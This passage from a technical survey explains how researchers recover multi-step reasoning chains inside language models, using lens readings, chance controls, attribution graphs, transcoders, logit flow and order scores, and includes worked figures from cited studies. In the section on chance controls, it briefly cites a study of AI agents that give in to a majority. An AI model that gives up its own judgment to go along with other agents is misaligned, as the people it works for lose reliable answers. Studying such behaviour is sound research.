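Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a forward search for cases where the solution is unknown. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each latent token and lists the calculations that could have produced it from the numbers available. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the reading changes as it should if the proposed calculation is right. In one problem, Ali had 22 medals and a friend had 5 fewer, and the readings included 17. This could have come from 22 − 5, or from 5 + 22 − 10, since the question also contained a 10. The first calculation passed all three checks and the second passed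 only one.

In the most readable model, this search found a chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. Chains were much rarer for wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that training on written solutions may have made these models unusually readable. They also do not claim that the models use the chains.

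An open search is harder for words because there is no arithmetic to narrow down the candidates. The Concept Lens takes possible first tokens from a J-lens or R-lens list, has the model complete them into phrases, and scores each phrase against the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tests this method on 2,400 prompts with known intermediate concepts, in five open models. When the right concept was added to the candidates by hand, it ranked in the top ten in at least one layer for 80.2–98.8% of prompts. When the method had to come up with the concept itself, the range was 23.1–61.9%, so finding the candidates was a major bottleneck.

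### Chains that appear by chance

An open search covers a huge number of possible chains. Suppose a model has 30 layers, the prompt has 10 positions, and we keep the top 10 tokens in each cell. This gives 30 × 10 × 10 = 3,000 readings. The reachability rule allows 23,925 pairs of cells, and each pair allows 10 × 10 combinations of tokens, so there are about 2.4 million possible chains of two concepts. The same calculation for three concepts gives about 893 million chains.

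If the lists were noise, with every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely, the word "Texas" would have about a 3% chance of appearing in the 3,000 readings. But a person searching freely would accept many other words. If 50 words would look like a sensible step between Dallas and Austin, the chance of finding at least one is about 78%.

Real readings are not independent. Neighbouring cells often share tokens, so there are fewer than 3,000 separate chances. But some tokens appear far more often than others, and Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier findings that the logit lens has this bias. We therefore have to use controls to measure how often chains occur by chance.

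*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a well-known case in neuroscience, in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show activity because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should treat their findings as statistical claims about causes, and that correcting for multiple comparisons will not be enough.

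One control is to track an unrelated concept from the same category. For the Dallas prompt, we could look for Ohio using the same threshold and cells as for Texas. If the lens tends to list states whenever a prompt mentions "state", Ohio will do about as well as Texas. A control from another category, such as "violin", would not reveal this. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used a similar control. It measured how often a bridge entity ranked in the top 100, minus how often a control bridge entity did. It then averaged this difference over a preregistered range of layers, so a chance result at a single layer has much less influence.

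Another control is to shuffle the prompts and look for one prompt's chain in another's readings. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this by testing each problem against five solutions of the same length from other problems. At least one of the five matched only 2–8% of the time, so their 65–93% is unlikely to be due to chance.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports such a comparison for a chess model with four positions for silent reasoning. The lens readings at these positions were mostly incoherent and looked similar whichever board the model was given. The vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 across different boards, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. We would have learned almost nothing about how the model analysed a particular board from a chain read at these positions.

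A researcher can also shuffle the ranks within each layer and repeat the search, as was done for the Concept Lens. Shuffling accounts for the number of layers searched, but it treats all tokens as equally likely to rank highly, so it does not correct for any bias the lens has towards common words.

These controls help little if the researcher adjusts the procedure until it gives a good result. Trying several thresholds, layer ranges and positions, then reporting only the best combination, enlarges the search without disclosing it. Researchers can avoid this by making these choices on one set of prompts and measuring success on a held-out set.

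### Reasoning trees from attention patterns

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to recover whole reasoning structures. Its method, MechanisticProbe, uses attention weights instead of lens readings. It represents the reasoning as a tree whose nodes are items in the prompt. The items the model needs first are at the bottom (height 0), and later steps are higher up. For example, to find the third-smallest number in a list, the model would first pick out the three smallest numbers and then choose the largest of them.

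The method averages the attention weights over all heads and keeps only the attention from the end of the prompt to earlier items. From these weights, one classifier predicts whether each item is needed, and a second predicts the height of each needed item. Both are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case from the most similar labelled cases. Hou and colleagues chose this simple type so that the classifiers would not learn to solve the task themselves.

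They scored each classifier against a baseline from a model with random weights:

S = (F − F_rand) / (1 − F_rand)

Here F is the classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, on the real model's attention, and F_rand is its F1 score on the random model's attention. If F is 0.9 and F_rand is 0.5, then S is 0.8. A score of 0 means the real model's attention was no more informative than the random model's.

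The three tasks were finding the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, judging whether statements are true based on given facts and rules (ProofWriter), and answering school science questions (ARC). The models, GPT-2 from 2019 and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA from 2023, are now old. The table gives S multiplied by 100.

| Task | Model | Needed items | Heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-th smallest, k from 2 to 8 | GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 6–26 | Under 1–21 |
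| k-th smallest, k from 2 to 8 | GPT-2 after fine-tuning | 77–94 | 88–98 |
| ProofWriter, 4 to 24 statements | LLaMA with four worked examples | 9–45 | 78–93 |
| ProofWriter, 4 to 24 statements | LLaMA after fine-tuning | 16–48 | 89–96 |
| ARC | LLaMA with four worked examples | 96–97 | 53–62 |

GPT-2 could not do the number task before fine-tuning, so its low scores at that stage are reassuring. On ProofWriter, the classifier identified the needed statements less accurately as the number of irrelevant ones grew. When Hou and colleagues added layers one at a time, the needed items became identifiable in the lower layers, but their heights did not until around layer 10 of 12 in fine-tuned GPT-2.

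They also tested whether GPT-2 used the attention they were reading. Removing the 10% of heads that attended most selectively to numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of the heads that attended most selectively to particular positions made little difference. But any way of finding the k-th smallest number requires comparing sizes, so this does not show that the model followed the two steps of the tree. In LLaMA, test accuracy on ProofWriter correlated at 0.71 with the score for heights and only 0.27 with the score for needed items.

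MechanisticProbe needs labelled reasoning trees, and the ones in these tests were shallow. For ProofWriter, the researchers kept only trees with a depth of 0 or 1. Since every node is an item in the prompt, the method cannot find a concept that does not appear there, such as Texas.

### Several chains at once

The basic procedure assumes that each step involves one concept. But Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found evidence that models can have many possible bridge entities active at once. For example, a model asked for the first letter of a banana's colour might activate yellow, brown and green in its middle layers, and then the letters y, b and g.

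They tested four open models of the time, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the capital or currency of the country. At each layer, they recorded the logit-lens scores of 117 countries and used them to predict the final scores of all the possible answers:

a₂ = Q a₁

Here a₁ is the list of country scores, a₂ is the list of answer scores, and Q is a matrix fitted separately for each type of question but shared across all celebrities. From about two thirds of the way up the models, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. In Llama 2 13B, the share ranged from 22% for the country's name in Russian to 86% for its calling code. Averaged over the types of question, country scores from the middle layers predicted the final answers better than answer scores from the same layers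 did.

The results also held, more weakly, for 100 invented people, whose birthplaces the models could not have learned. A Q fitted on real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation on average.

If several countries contribute to the answer, the most active countries should correspond to the most active answers. For the top ten countries averaged over prompts, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.99 for capitals in Llama 2 13B, but −0.10 in Llama 3 8B.

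Shalev and colleagues did not intervene on the country scores, so they could not show that those scores caused the answers. They argue that matching rankings are hard to explain if the countries and answers become active independently. This seems right for an isolated match, but a French-sounding name could raise the scores of both France and Paris, and to a lesser extent those of Belgium and Brussels, without the model using the country to find the capital.

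If the finding is right, choosing only the strongest concept at each step can give a misleading chain. The finding also complicates using controls from the same category, because a "wrong" country may be one of the model's actual candidates. A control with no obvious connection to the prompt would be safer.

The alternative is a weighted set of chains. Liu and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible paths:

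P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(path | prompt) × P(answer | path, prompt)

Suppose we ask a model for the currency of a singer's birthplace. The chain through France has a weight of 0.6, the chain through Belgium 0.3, and a direct chain with no country 0.1. If they give "euro" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the total probability of "euro" is 0.54 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.86. The chain through France is the strongest and gives the right currency, but it accounts for only about 63% of that total.

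The weights are hard to find. Liu and colleagues use the formula to explain how they designed their interventions, but do not estimate a weight for each path. Lens probabilities can't replace the weights, because the model may not use a concept that the lens can read. The formula is also a simplification, because a transformer does not pick one path per run, and later layers may combine France and Belgium in ways that a sum of separate paths does not capture. Estimating how much each path matters requires interventions, such as removing France and measuring how far the probability of "euro" falls.

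Candidates can also replace each other over time. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, decoded a model's preferred answer at every step of its internal processing on multiple-choice questions. The model first spread probability over several options, then favoured one, and in 32% of cases switched to another. The option it dropped was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the right one. A procedure that joins peaks in order would wrongly list that option as a step towards the final answer.

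## Building chains from attribution graphs and logit flow

The lens-based procedure finds concepts first and then looks for links between them. Researchers can also find the links first. They split one run of the model into small components, calculate how much each contributes to later ones, and follow the largest contributions from the prompt to the answer. They then work out which concepts the components represent.

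### Sparse features and transcoders

Computations are hard to trace through neurons, the individual units inside each MLP, even though these are the obvious components to start with. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a meaningful concept is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so a graph that includes them all becomes too large to read.

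Sparse features are artificial units that researchers train to replace the neurons. They are called sparse because only a few are active at any one time. A transcoder is a network of these features trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. If these all mention Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

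a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in a smaller 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

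### From one prompt to a graph

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoder features and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the real output. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

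The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation. Like the J-lens matrix, w comes from derivatives, but it belongs to one prompt and is not an average over many. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, one that pushes the model to output "Austin". It then contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and the error terms contribute −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4.

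To measure longer routes, the researchers make all the edge weights positive and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.5 of the input to the output token, the path has a strength of 0.2. A direct edge of 0.1 from "Texas" to the output would raise the total influence of "Texas" to 0.3. For a whole graph with a matrix A of scaled edges, the total influences are

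B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where each power of A covers paths with that number of edges. A candidate chain therefore gets a number for its links as well as its concepts. If the researchers make the edges positive by taking absolute values, however, a contribution against the answer counts as much as one in its favour.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues track what is lost in pruning with a completeness score. This is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than from error terms or pruned nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. On one prompt, stricter pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

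Finally, the researchers grouped features with similar roles into supernodes, such as one for all the features related to Texas. They did this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. Feature labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, they first labeled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

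Cross-layer features make the graph shorter, but they can hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts reinforced each other. This interaction did not appear in the cross-layer graph. In a cross-layer graph, a feature may therefore appear at a lower layer than the one where the model finishes building the concept.

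Freezing attention causes a more serious gap. The graph shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why. In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text after "(b)", but left out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this problem made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

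Error terms can also end a trace early, because nothing in the graph leads into them. When the researchers gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

### The Dallas study

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the Dallas prompt. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features. Both the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups promoted "say Austin", so the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin had a second branch that carried the instruction to name a capital. The shortcut mentioned earlier ran alongside this two-step route.

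The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it against the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting the group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

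For the swap, they made a second graph from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also tried replacements that were not US states, which needed stronger activation to change the answer.

The Sacramento result is the best evidence in the study, because replacing Texas with California changed the answer to California's capital. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the technique blocks indirect effects below a chosen layer, so direct effects on features there are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. They chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which limited their ability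 to adjust them to fit the results. But because the shortcut was also present, we can't tell from the swap how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas.

The Dallas prompt is also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

Some graphs do not reduce to a chain. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the last digit on one path and the approximate size of the sum on others, then combined them into 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so the last digit had changed but the estimate of size had not. A chain that listed only 36, 59 and 95 would leave out these separate paths.

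### Comparing graphs with the original model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically by removing features one at a time and comparing the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single link between nearby layers than for a long chain.

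*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares circuit tracing's explanation of a behaviour in GPT-2 Small with an earlier one. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain neurons in this model promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which predicted the model's tokens with 59% accuracy.

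Several influential features were active just before large numbers, as expected. But the feature with the strongest link to the output "18" promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Goodfire selected features from one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the labels sounded right even where the features' behaviour differed from the known mechanism.

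### Automatic grouping with probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret the graph for one prompt. They automate the grouping of features with probe prompts, which are four or five short sentences about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role and a name based on where it is most active.

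For example, one feature was most active at the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. Across the probes, it was also active at "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", so its label under the rules was "Say (capital)" rather than a detector for "is".

The Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 Google model, had 1,182 features. The method grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes and reached a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a human-made version that used only 21 features.

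Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by suppressing the features for one example, such as Indiana, and amplifying those for another, such as Minnesota. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. As a control, they used the same number of random features in each layer, drawn from outside the labelled groups.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
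|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing features by their influence in the graph, without using the labels, succeeded for only 4.2% of the state pairs. With Dallas as the target and the 49 other states as sources, Birardi and Paulo's groups produced "Austin" in 40 cases and the human-made groups in 38. Attention was free to change during all these swaps, so the results do not depend on freezing it.

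The success rates are the best of several attempts. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, and searched for a better strength if the default failed. They ran a similar search over strengths for the random control and took the best of three feature sets, so the extra attempts can hardly explain the gap.

But many of the swaps do not test the chain. If a swap amplifies the features for "Sacramento", the model may output "Sacramento" without using California. The results are good evidence that the labels pick out the right features. To find out whether the state is a step towards the capital, we would need to look at the swaps that changed only the state features. All four sets of questions also require only two-hop factual recall, so the method remains untested on longer reasoning.

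### Automatic descriptions with ADAG

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether tracing needs trained features. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of components as the features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features easier to interpret than neurons. The two results are compatible, since a small set of components can still be hard to label.

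In *ADAG* (2026), the same researchers build graphs from neurons and automate the interpretation. For each neuron, they calculate how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. They then measure how similar two neurons are on each set of contributions and combine the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Two neurons are therefore grouped together only if they respond to similar words and push the model towards similar outputs.

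A language model writes a description of each group. A second model then predicts the group's contributions from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On eight groups that people had selected for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's descriptions.

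Arora and colleagues then ran the whole method on questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024. They set the number of groups to 64 by hand. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Turning off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When a group labelled "capital city first token" was turned off, the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%.

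The second change suggests that the model had Texas available and needed the other group to get from Texas to the capital. But automatic grouping seems to have merged the city in the prompt and the bridge entity into one "Dallas Texas" group, so turning that group off cannot separate the first hop from the second.

### Skill paths

An attribution graph contains many paths, and researchers may want to extract a single one. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this in GPT-2 Small, with attention heads and MLPs as the components. Its paths represent skills, such as induction (continuing a pattern like "A B … A" with "B"), rather than concepts.

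It is hard to remove one path without disturbing others, because several can run through the same MLP. The output of an MLP for a combined input is not the sum of its outputs for the separate inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore add a compensation term for the difference:

MLP(attention + x) = MLP(attention) + MLP(x) + compensation

They then make three graphs for each text: one for the original, one for a version meant to trigger only the text's other skills, and one for a version meant to isolate the effect of the last token. They attribute a path to the skill if, in a large enough share of texts, it appears only in the original's graph. A similar control might help with concept chains by excluding paths that would appear regardless of the question.

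Removing 500 random paths left 18–30% of the model's outputs unchanged, while removing a skill's own 325 to 622 paths left at most 1% unchanged. But removing one skill's paths also damaged the other skills, leaving at most 8% of their outputs unchanged. For instance, when the paths for learning from examples in the prompt were removed, the model almost lost the simpler skill of using information from the previous token.

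Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills build on simple ones. In one version of their method, 74% of the connections in the induction paths were also in the previous-token paths. This overlap could explain the result, but it also means the removal test does not show that a path is specific to its skill.

### Logit flow and the stages of recall

Logit flow, from Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, traces contributions without training any new features. Logits are the raw token scores before softmax. The method asks how much a neuron's output v increases the probability of the model's final answer s when added to the residual stream h:

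Imp(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

The probabilities come from the logit lens. If adding v raises the probability of the answer from 2% to 4%, the neuron's importance is log 2, or about 0.69.

This works for neurons in the upper layers that promote the answer directly. Neurons in lower layers may instead help by activating those higher up. To find them, Yu and colleagues take the 300 most important attention neurons, small units within the attention heads, and measure how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them. They then add up the scores at each layer and position to map where the answer comes from.

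They applied this to 889 single-hop questions in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. One example is "Mozart's mother is", with the answer "Maria". They found four stages:

1. At the name, MLP neurons add information about Mozart.
2. Attention neurons at the same position extract features of Mozart, including both "Maria" and "Leopold", his father.
3. At the relation word "mother" and the last token, MLP neurons process these features together with the relation.
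4. Attention and MLP neurons at those positions extract the answer, "Maria".

The activations at "Mozart" cannot depend on the relation, which comes later. As a check, Yu and colleagues compared the scores of the correct answer and the competing one. The difference was small in every layer at the name, but it rose sharply after about layer 19 or 20 at the relation word and the last token.

### Why the second hop fails

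The two-hop version is "Mozart's mother's spouse is", with the answer "Leopold". Yu and colleagues tested 568 such questions whose entities were all people. Llama 2 7B answered 52.3% correctly. In 42.4% it gave the bridge entity (here, "Maria"), and in 5.3% it skipped the first relation (here, giving Mozart's own wife, "Constanze").

The model relied more on the first relation word when it answered incorrectly. In an activation patching test, that word's position accounted for 1.66% of the importance for correct answers and 5.43% for wrong ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 4.98% and 18.00%.

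Yu and colleagues explain this by the layers at which each step happens. The upper layers at the "mother" position contain "Maria" because the model has processed the text up to that point as if it were the single-hop question. In the failed cases, the last token picked up this information at around layer 28 of a model with layers 0–31. Layers 7–20 add information about a person, so "Maria" arrived too late to go through them. The few remaining layers increased the probability of "Leopold" a little, but increased that of "Maria" more.

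This partly agrees with the hypothesis of Biran and colleagues (2024) that models fail when they complete the first hop too late to use the layers that store the second fact. Yu and colleagues add that the bridge entity competes with the answer. A strong reading for a bridge entity can therefore mean that the model is about to give it as the answer.

Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer use the results of higher layers. The model first processes the prompt normally. A lower layer then attends to the states that the higher layers produced at every position and adds the result to its own input, and the model reruns the layers above it. After training on one set of two-hop questions, the mechanism carried information from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token in the Mozart example, a link that the reachability rule would wrongly exclude.

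In small models trained from scratch on addition, a one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy without back attention and 93.8% with it. A two-layer transformer reached 92.5%. All three were trained on the same data, so the comparison between designs is fair, although back attention also gives the one-layer model a second pass through its layer.

The researchers then added back attention to five open models from 2023 and 2024. Accuracy on two-hop factual questions rose from 3.9–11.5% to 34.6–47.8%, and gains on four other reasoning datasets ranged from about 1 to 68 percentage points. But they had trained the back attention on these tasks and compared it with the original models, which had no such training. Some of the improvement may come from the training itself, and measuring how much would require a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

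## Scoring the order of the concepts

If a model answers the Dallas prompt one hop at a time, "Texas" should become readable before "Austin". An order score measures how closely the readings follow the sequence a question requires. Computing it takes little work because it uses only the layer at which each concept appears and needs no intervention.

### Definition and chance levels

Researchers usually report order as average layers or as curves. A simple way to turn it into one number is to take the share of concept pairs that appear in the required order:

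O = C / N

The score is C/N, where N is the number of pairs of concepts and C is the number of those pairs in which the concept that should come first has the lower first decodable layer. The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has the concepts 21, 42 and 49, which make three pairs. Suppose they first become decodable at layers 12, 20 and 17, respectively. Then 21 comes before both of the others, as it should, but 42 comes after 49, so the score is 2/3.

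The score is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau subtracts D, the number of pairs in the wrong order:

τ = (C − D) / N

τ runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Without ties, τ = 2O − 1, so a score of O = 2/3 corresponds to τ = 1/3.

An order score should count only pairs in which one concept depends on the other. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model can recall 74 and 6 in either order, but it needs both before it can compute 80. Of the three pairs, only the two that include 80 should count.

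If every order is equally likely, the average score is 1/2 for a chain of any length. The chance of a perfect score is 1/2 for two concepts, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four, because n concepts can appear in n! orders. For the tungsten and carbon sum, the chance is 1/3, since 80 only has to come last. The right order on a single two-hop prompt is therefore very weak evidence. The chance of getting the right order by luck on at least 15 of 20 such prompts is only about 2%.

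These figures assume that all orders are equally likely, which is often false. When a model answers correctly, the answer has to be near the top of the lens's list in the last layers, so its peak will usually come last whether or not the model used the intermediate concepts. For 21, 42 and 49, this leaves only the order of 21 and 42 to chance, so the chance of a perfect score is close to 1/2 rather than 1/6. On the Dallas prompt, "Ohio" would probably peak before "Austin" too. Control concepts like "Ohio" give a more realistic chance level than the formula.

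### Ties, thresholds and peaks

When two concepts first become readable at the same layer, giving the pair half a point seems fairer than giving it nothing, since in many transformers each layer's MLP works on what that layer's attention has just brought in. Attention could bring "Texas" to the last token and the MLP could then produce "Austin", and both would appear in the layer's output. Half a point also keeps the relation τ = 2O − 1. A stricter rule gives the pair nothing, on the grounds that a concept in one cell cannot affect another cell at the same layer.

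The threshold can change the score as well. The invented ranks given earlier for the Dallas prompt produce these results if we read both concepts over "is":

| Rule | Layer for "Texas" | Layer for "Austin" | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer in the top 3 | None | 26 | Undefined |
| First layer in the top 10 | 22 | 22 | 0.5 |
| First layer in the top 20 | 18 | 22 | 1 |
| First layer in the top 100 | 18 | 18 | 0.5 |
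| Peak | 22 | 26 | 1 |

An order that holds across a range of thresholds is more convincing than one that depends on a single rule.

When a concept never passes the threshold, the pairs that include it have no score. Researchers usually drop those prompts, but the prompts that remain are the ones on which the lens worked best, and they may not be typical.

First layers and peaks can also give different scores. Suppose "Austin" briefly enters the top 10 at layer 8 because the model associates it with Dallas, "Texas" enters at layer 14, and "Austin" returns and reaches first place at layer 26. The score is 0 using first layers and 1 using peaks. Peaks describe the derivation better in this case, but as explained above, they favour the expected order even when there was no derivation, so it is best to report both scores.

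### Arithmetic and two-step tasks

The J-lens readings described earlier for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5 get a perfect score, since 21 reached first place before 42, and 49 came last. This alone would be weak evidence, because the answer had to come last and, with the 25 evenly spaced layers Gurnee and colleagues used, 21 and 42 reached first place only about two readings apart.

A patching experiment provides much stronger evidence. To change 21 to another number, such as 30, the researchers averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum was 30 and subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21. They added the difference to the residual stream at one layer at a time and measured how far the output moved towards 67, the answer that 30 would give (30 × 2 + 7).

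With layers numbered on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the model to 100 at the top, changing 21 flipped the answer at around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. Changing 42 flipped it at around layer 79, and changing 49 flipped it only in the last few layers. Each number had reached first place in the lens at about the depth where changing it flipped the answer, so the lens and the patches gave the same order and similar depths, although for only one calculation.

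Gurnee and colleagues found similar evidence in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using two-hop factual questions. They swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer for an alternative, over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" had worked only because its direction also contained some of the answer "8", the two effects should have appeared at the same depth.

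Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, studied 15 two-step tasks in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to give a word's antonym and capitalize its first letter, so "fast" became "Slow". The prompts contained five worked examples but no instructions or intermediate steps. At the last position, the logit lens showed the intermediate answer, "slow", peaking in the middle layers before the final answer overtook it.

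The researchers also blocked attention to the worked examples from a chosen layer upwards. When the block started at an early layer, the models tended to give an intermediate answer, and when it started later, they gave the final answer. Since the models could learn the task only from the examples, this suggests that they picked up the two steps at different depths. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a lens.

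A model could also capitalise "fast" first and then find the antonym of "Fast". The researchers allowed for this by checking the result of each step separately. An order score for such a task has to accept either order.

### Early and late stages in *Hopping Too Late*

Much of the evidence for an early and a late stage in answering factual questions comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). It tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, which are now old. The researchers built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

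To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model still answered it after they removed either "Imagine" or "the performer of". For each model, they then took a sample of questions that it answered correctly, and another of questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity became decodable at two positions, the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and the last token ("is"). These are the averages for correct answers:

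| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" in an earlier layer than the answer did at "is". Biran and colleagues concluded that the lower layers find the bridge entity, the middle layers carry information about it to the last token, and the upper layers find the answer. To test for the transfer in the middle layers, they looked for the bridge entity at "is" and blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" in windows of seven layers. At least one of their methods detected the transfer in 78–97% of correct cases.

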